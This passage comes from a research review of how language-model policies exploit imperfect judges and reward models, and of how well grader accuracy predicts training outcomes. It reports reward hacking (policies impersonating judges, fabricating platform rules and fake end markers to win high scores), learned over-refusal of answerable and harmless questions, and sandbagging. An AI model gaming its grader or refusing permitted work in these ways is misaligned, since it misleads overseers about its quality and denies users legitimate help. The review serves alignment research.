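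A judge can also do harm by rejecting good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using judges of similar or larger size. A correct answer earned the full reward if the judge accepted it and nothing if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" always earned half. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the 8-billion model was tested on new questions about such capitals, and it refused to answer 98% of those it had known the answers to. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

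To check the cause, they changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Under a more lenient grader, the refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them all. Arunkumar and colleagues had found that underrating good answers mostly wastes part of the training signal. Here it did more damage, because the policy could earn more reward with another response. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no such refusals, but the harmful judge was no smaller than its student. It did harm because its errors fell on one kind of question.

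### Making the judge answer first

Zhou changed how the judge worked but kept the same models. When told to solve the problem itself with the policy's answer already in view, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The test had only 128 problems, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one wrong answer.

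Zhou explains this by *anchoring*, meaning that the judge's reasoning leans towards the answer it has been shown. Once the judge has committed to its own answer, it accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake. If the two models' errors are independent,

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-a,$$

where $a$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. A judge that solves 93% of them can accept at most 7%. When a judge that never saw the policy's answers supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Accuracy stayed flat, however, so the safer reward didn't teach the policy any mathematics.

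The fix cut false positives about sixtyfold without changing either model's capability, which is strong evidence that the gap is not the sole cause. But the formula still depends on capability, because the judge has to be able to do the task. In Zhou's programming test, where the judge picked the best of 16 programs, committing first reduced the overstatement of quality from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It raised the overstatement from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

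Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of short programs, and a score combining visible tests with Claude Opus 4.8's verdict decided which ones seeded the next batch. On an interval-merging task, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests, and Opus found the faulty line and praised it. When Opus had to commit to its own solution before judging, both counts fell to zero. On a duration-parsing task, Opus's own solution was wrong, and committing first raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of those runs, the final programs had the same hidden-test score as Opus's solution.

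A judge that commits to its own answer before seeing the policy's is in effect a weak supervisor with fixed labels. The policy can't change the answer it is compared with, so it gets the most reward by predicting the judge's answers, and the results should resemble those of the copying experiments. The policy will tend to learn the judge's predictable errors and may avoid the others, but optimizing for the judge's reward can't make it much worse than the judge.

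That does offer protection, but it stops working when the policy is much more capable than the judge. The DeepMind judge solved only two thirds of its problems, so if it committed to its own answers first, it would reject correct answers to the other third. The method also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, and many of the tasks for which developers most need a judge don't have one.

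Gozel's other comparison fits the gap account poorly. When a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the interval task without committing first, only 4 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. Haiku is almost certainly weaker in general than the Sonnet model that wrote the programs, but it solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one. This was a single run on one small task, but general capability was clearly a poor guide to which judge would be exploited.

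### Whether the studies conflict

The DeepMind and Wang experiments agree where they overlap. The DeepMind policy fooled a weakened judge faster, and Wang's policies fooled the smaller judge in each family to a greater extent. The studies disagree on the explanation, and neither covers a wide enough range of gaps between policy and judge to settle it. Wang's judges were mostly stronger than their policies. The DeepMind policy started slightly less accurate than its judge, and its best accuracy was only about six points above the judge's. No one in these studies trained a policy that was far better than its judge at the task and compared it with a weaker policy under the same judge.

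The accounts may also overlap. A policy far ahead of its judge could produce work that the judge can't check, so the gap would do damage by raising the judge's error rate. In Wang's table, every judge had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, which hints at this effect. The drop was small, and the larger policy didn't fool the judges faster or more severely, but it was still only a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 61% of grade-school problems.

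The gap might also affect what kind of exploit the policy learns, rather than how quickly it learns one. Wang's policies fooled their judges with fluent solutions that set up the problem wrongly or made arithmetic errors. In one, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28. The DeepMind policy learned to impersonate its judge. The difference may arise because DeepMind's policy was more capable, but the two studies also used different problems, prompts, training methods and judges, so the comparison is weak evidence.

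Finally, the damage could rise suddenly once the gap reaches a certain size. Wang cites earlier work in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, with abrupt jumps at certain levels of ability, and accepts that testing only two policy sizes can't rule out such a threshold.

### A test with clearly weaker judges

A better test would keep one frozen judge and train a series of policies against it, ranging from much worse than the judge at solving the problems to much better. Varying how much reasoning one policy may do, as Zhou did, would change its ability without changing its model family. The researchers would choose each policy's problems so that all the policies start with about the same success rate, and so have the same room for error. They would repeat the series with a second judge, and again with the true answers as the reward to see how much each policy could have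 learned.

The gap account predicts that with the judge fixed, stronger policies' accuracy will peak earlier and fall further, and that pairs with equal gaps will behave alike even if their judges differ. The grader account predicts that policies facing the same judge will fail similarly, apart from differences in how accurately the judge marks their answers at the start. If the judge starts out less accurate on a stronger policy's answers and that causes the damage, the gap matters, but a developer could detect the problem by checking the judge on a sample of the policy's answers before training. If the judge starts out equally accurate on every policy's answers but its accuracy still falls sooner with the strongest policies, no check at the start would reveal the problem, and results from evenly matched models would be a poor guide to supervising much stronger ones.

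## Whether accuracy on fixed data predicts how a grader holds up

Two graders can be equally accurate on a policy's starting answers and still lead the trained policy to opposite results. In the three-type example, 30% of the answers are correct, 69% are plainly wrong and 1% are polished but wrong. Suppose one grader gives these types hard verdicts of 1, 0 and 1, and another gives them the scores the strong student learned, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.95. If any score above one half counts as a pass, the two graders agree on every answer. Both grade 99% of the answers correctly and have a PGR of 0.91.

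The table shows the share of correct answers after a policy trains against each grader with a KL penalty. A larger $L$ again means more optimization pressure.

| $L$ | Hard verdicts (1, 0, 1) | Graded scores (0.90, 0.10, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 8.2 | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| 68 | 96.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 96.8% | 16.8% |
| No penalty | 96.8% | 0% |

The hard verdicts give correct and polished wrong answers the same reward, so the ratio of correct to polished wrong answers stays at 30 to 1, meaning 96.8% of them are correct. The graded scores are 0.05 higher for polished wrong answers than for correct ones, which leads to the collapse described earlier.

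Accuracy doesn't distinguish these graders because it depends only on whether each score is above or below one half, while training responds to differences between scores on the same side. It also weights each kind of answer by how often it appears at the start of training, so misgrading polished wrong answers can never lower accuracy by more than one percentage point.

Developers usually test reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. This helps only a little in predicting how a grader holds up. If each pair matches a correct answer with a wrong one from the starting policy, the wrong answer is plainly wrong in 98.6% of pairs, and both graders order all of those correctly. On the other 1.4%, the hard grader gives a tie and the graded one scores the wrong answer higher. Counting ties as half right, the hard grader's ranking accuracy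 is 99.3% and the graded one's is 98.6%.

Ranking graders by accuracy can even put them in the wrong order. A grader that scored the three kinds of answer 0.45, 0.10 and 0.40 would mark every answer wrong and so be only 70% accurate, but a policy trained against it would end up giving only correct answers.

Rounding the student's scores to 0 or 1 would prevent the policy's failure in this example, but only because correct answers and polished wrong answers happen to round to the same number. Ties are also unreliable protection in a neural network, because training can shift probability between answers that earn equal rewards, as Moya and colleagues showed.

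### Equally accurate reward models, different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much this matters in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the standard of true quality, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They measured each proxy's ranking accuracy on a fixed test set, then optimized a policy against the proxy and compared the policy's true gain with the gain from optimizing directly against the standard.

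More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. But proxies of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. The experiment probably overstates how well accuracy predicts policy quality, because the proxies differed mainly in how many random errors their labels contained, and training averages out random errors. The 90 pairs also come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

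Accuracy best predicted the policy's performance under best-of-n when the test pairs set middling answers against poor ones, and under PPO when they set the best answers against middling ones. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder and so moves the policy to answers near the top, where the grader's judgment then matters most. In the three-type example, the equivalent test would compare only correct answers with polished wrong ones, and the graded scores get every one of those pairs wrong.

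The same paper tests the regressional label. If true quality and the grader's error are independent and both follow bell curves, ranking accuracy $a$ fixes the fraction in the earlier formula:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

Optimizing against a grader with 75% ranking accuracy would then raise true quality by half a point for each point of score, and with 90% accuracy the gain would be about 0.9. Two graders with equal accuracy would give the same results, and neither would make true quality fall. The experiments didn't match this. With one reward model as the standard, true scores hardly fell as KL divergence grew, but with another they fell for nearly every proxy. So regressional Goodhart explained only part of the results, even among graders with mostly random label errors.

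A year later, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, scoring 113 reward models on a benchmark where the grader has to pick the one good answer out of four. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers the same models chose by best-of-16. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the benchmark separated bad graders from decent ones, but decent and good graders produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy when the two had started from different models.

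These PPO results show the peak quality a policy reached, not how long its grader held up. Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty and reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so any later decline wouldn't appear. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that in control tasks, too, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar quality.

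The correlation is weaker still when the graders differ in more ways. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models and used another reward model as the measure of true quality. They corrected ranking accuracy for harmless errors by forgiving a wrong ranking when every worse answer scored below the policy's average. The corrected measure usually predicted the policies better, but its correlation with the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. It wouldn't separate the two graders in the example either, because a polished wrong answer scores far above the average and the measure counts each harmful error once, however much damage it does.

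Accuracy on fixed data is a weak predictor of how a grader holds up partly because a reward model can rank pairs well but give the policy's answers nearly equal scores, which provide little signal for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that more accurate reward models don't necessarily train better policies, and therefore considers the spread of scores along with accuracy.

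The kind of error also matters more than the rate. In a programming experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score was 0.892 with a checker that misjudged 5% of both right and wrong programs at random. It fell only to 0.869 when the checker misjudged 30% of both, though the runs used a single random seed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), random errors mostly delayed training, but training stalled or collapsed when the checker consistently passed wrong answers that contained a certain keyword.

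### When the answers come from somewhere else

PGR is measured on a fixed test set, which usually resembles the data the grader learned from. Le and colleagues reported the accuracy of reward models on datasets the models hadn't trained on, and found that gains on familiar data often fail to transfer. The models in the table all learned from HelpSteer3, a dataset of helpfulness comparisons. The supervisor was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the others had 8 billion.

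| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, plain copying | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, kept close to the pretrained model | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Ceiling, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

On familiar data, a developer would choose the plain copy over the student with the confidence loss, which did worse than its own supervisor. On both unfamiliar datasets, the student with the confidence loss beat the plain copy, by 6.6 points on one and 2.8 on the other.

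The ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, also did poorly. It reached only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, where a model of the same size trained on that dataset's own labels reached 72.6%. Across all the transfer tests, plain students scored 6.37 points below models trained on the target dataset. Students trained on correct labels from the original dataset would still have been 5.22 points behind, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the gap.

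Most of the loss had a cause other than weak supervision, which is partly encouraging, but the result counts against using PGR to predict how a grader will hold up. PGR compares a student with a ceiling that shares the larger weakness, so a student can score a perfect 1 and still grade unfamiliar answers poorly. In the harmlessness experiments, one student whose supervisor and ceiling scored almost the same had a PGR of about 15 on its own dataset, yet did slightly worse than its supervisor on another.

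Le and colleagues used some of their reward models to choose the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The students that were kept close to the pretrained model chose best, beating plain copies by 2.22 points on average, and the students ranked in the same order by ranking accuracy. But choosing among four answers puts very light optimization pressure on a grader, and they trained no policy against these graders.

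### A judge trained on another judge's labels

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to testing the whole chain from fixed labels to a trained grader to a policy. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b supplied the labels by scoring about 164,000 answers to everyday requests from 0 to 9. The Meta and Yale researchers trained smaller judges on these scores, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each frozen judge, for up to 1,200 steps without a KL penalty. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

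Some of the small judges gave a score straight away, and others reasoned first. Most of the judges that reasoned had learned by imitating the labelling judge's written reasoning. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha on fixed data, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the labelling judge | Policy's score from the labelling judge |
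|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls by the end |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given a rubric | 89.7 | Falls by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Falls by the end |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitated the labelling judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitated the labelling judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Agreement on fixed data doesn't predict the results in the last column. Two judges with agreement of 86.0 and 85.9 led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement led to a fall. Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

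Other work on reasoning graders has found the opposite mismatch. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reasoning reward models that beat non-reasoning ones on validation data but lost that advantage, and often fell behind, once policies were trained against them.

The rising scores in the table turned out to be false. The researchers read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion reasoning judge and found the same trick in all of them. Asked for an essay on habits for success, the policy refused and claimed that a platform rule forbade writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rulebook that banned what the user had asked for. The labelling judge gave such answers high marks. The judge's instructions already warned against this kind of manipulation, and adding rules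 against this particular trick didn't help.

The trick also worked on a model that had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the trained Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 did. It won only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two policies built on Qwen models didn't reach the same level. In a separate run, an 8-billion-parameter judge was trained to compare two answers instead of scoring one. It agreed with the labelling judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the policy trained against it won 86% even on the hard prompts. That policy added extra requirements to its answers, and GPT-4.1 often treated them as the user's.

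In this experiment a strong model labelled data for weaker ones, the reverse of weak-to-strong supervision, so it can't show how much a strong student would correct a weak supervisor's errors. But it does show what can happen when a judge learns to imitate its labeller's reasoning. A likely explanation for the table is that the judges without access to that reasoning had faults of their own, which the labeller could detect once the policy exploited them. The judges that imitated the reasoning probably shared more of the labeller's faults, so the labeller missed the policy's exploits too. If the labeller were a weak supervisor, it would likewise miss the failures of a policy optimized against a student that copied it very faithfully.

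The scoring method may have contributed. To give the policy a finer signal, Liu, Yu and colleagues averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking its most likely score. This resembles the graded scores in the two-grader example, where the finer signal caused the damage, but Liu, Yu and colleagues didn't test whole-number scores for comparison.

The result also weakens some earlier evidence, because many studies use a stronger model's scores as their measure of true quality. A fall in those scores is still good evidence that something went wrong, but a rise is much weaker evidence of success unless someone has read the answers.

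### What carries over

Accuracy is still worth measuring first. Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for strong training, and their results support using it to discard poor graders and to choose graders for best-of-n. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect verifiers, cites work in which training against judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while training against judges with 92% or more improved it. Those cut-offs don't hold everywhere. In the Meta experiment described in the last section, even a judge that graded little more than half of solutions correctly improved its policy. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt a grader, but it doesn't establish that training against it will fail.

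The kinds of error a grader makes on fixed data predict how it fails under optimization better than its error rate does, since a student tends to copy the same bias that a policy exploits. For example, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model that gives high scores for refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Policies trained mainly for harmlessness then refused such questions, and a separate reward model penalised the refusals.

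A fixed-label experiment can reveal this kind of error if it reports scores and frequencies for each kind of answer instead of an average. Wang cites a preregistered study of programming tasks in which an audit of the grader before training tracked the false positives that training went on to reward. Such an audit will miss any trick the starting policy hardly ever uses. The scores of Liu's policies rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests the policies took that long to find what worked.

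### An experiment that could decide between the views

No published experiment has trained the same strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and against that supervisor's grades on the same task. Competition maths with numerical answers would be a suitable task. A program would check each final answer against a correct answer hidden from every model, so no policy could raise its measured quality by persuading a judge.

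The weak model would first mark a large sample of the strong model's solutions, and the researchers would use it to forecast accuracy at each level of grader score, as in the earlier test of the third view. They would then run four procedures:

1. **Fixed labels.** The strong model learns to predict the weak model's marks, which gives a strong student and its PGR. A separate copy imitates the solutions marked right, so that this procedure also produces a policy to plot.
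2. **Best-of-n.** The weak grader picks from up to several thousand of the strong model's solutions per problem.
3. **Training against the weak grader.** The grader stays frozen, and the run continues well past any peak in accuracy.
4. **Training against the strong student.** The student from the first procedure replaces the weak grader, and everything else stays the same.

The main plot would show true accuracy against KL divergence from the starting policy. The researchers should also plot accuracy against the grader's score, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning increase KL divergence at different rates. The three views imply different curves.

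| Procedure | Copying and searching fail differently | Results carry over through a better grader | Optimization is imitation by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | One gain, with no collapse | One gain, and a PGR that forecasts the last row | The first short stretch of a common curve |
| Best-of-n | Rises, then falls at large n | Rises, then falls because the grader is weak | Follows the forecast made from the sample |
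| Training against the weak grader | Rises, then falls | Peaks early, then falls | Matches best-of-n at equal grader scores |
| Training against the strong student | Falls about as early, despite a high PGR | Peaks higher and at a larger KL divergence | Falls where the student's scores for each kind of error imply |

The last row tests the first two views against each other. If the curve in that row stays up much longer than the weak grader's, fixed-label research has a direct use in reinforcement learning. If the two curves fall together and the policies make the same kinds of mistake, the student has inherited the errors that matter, and its PGR reflected other errors. The third view depends on how accurate the forecast from the sample is.

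Another useful run would train by imitation on the weak model's own solutions before training against its scores. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that weak demonstrations and weak rewards were each unreliable alone but effective together.

A single student gives only one PGR and one curve, so it can't show whether PGR predicts anything. The researchers should repeat the last procedure with students trained in several ways, for example by plain copying, with the confidence loss, and with the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. At least two of these students should have the same PGR but score the most persuasive wrong answers differently. If PGR is the better predictor, policies trained against those two students will fail at about the same point. If the two-grader calculation is better, the policy trained against the student that scores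 persuasive wrong answers above correct ones will fail much sooner.
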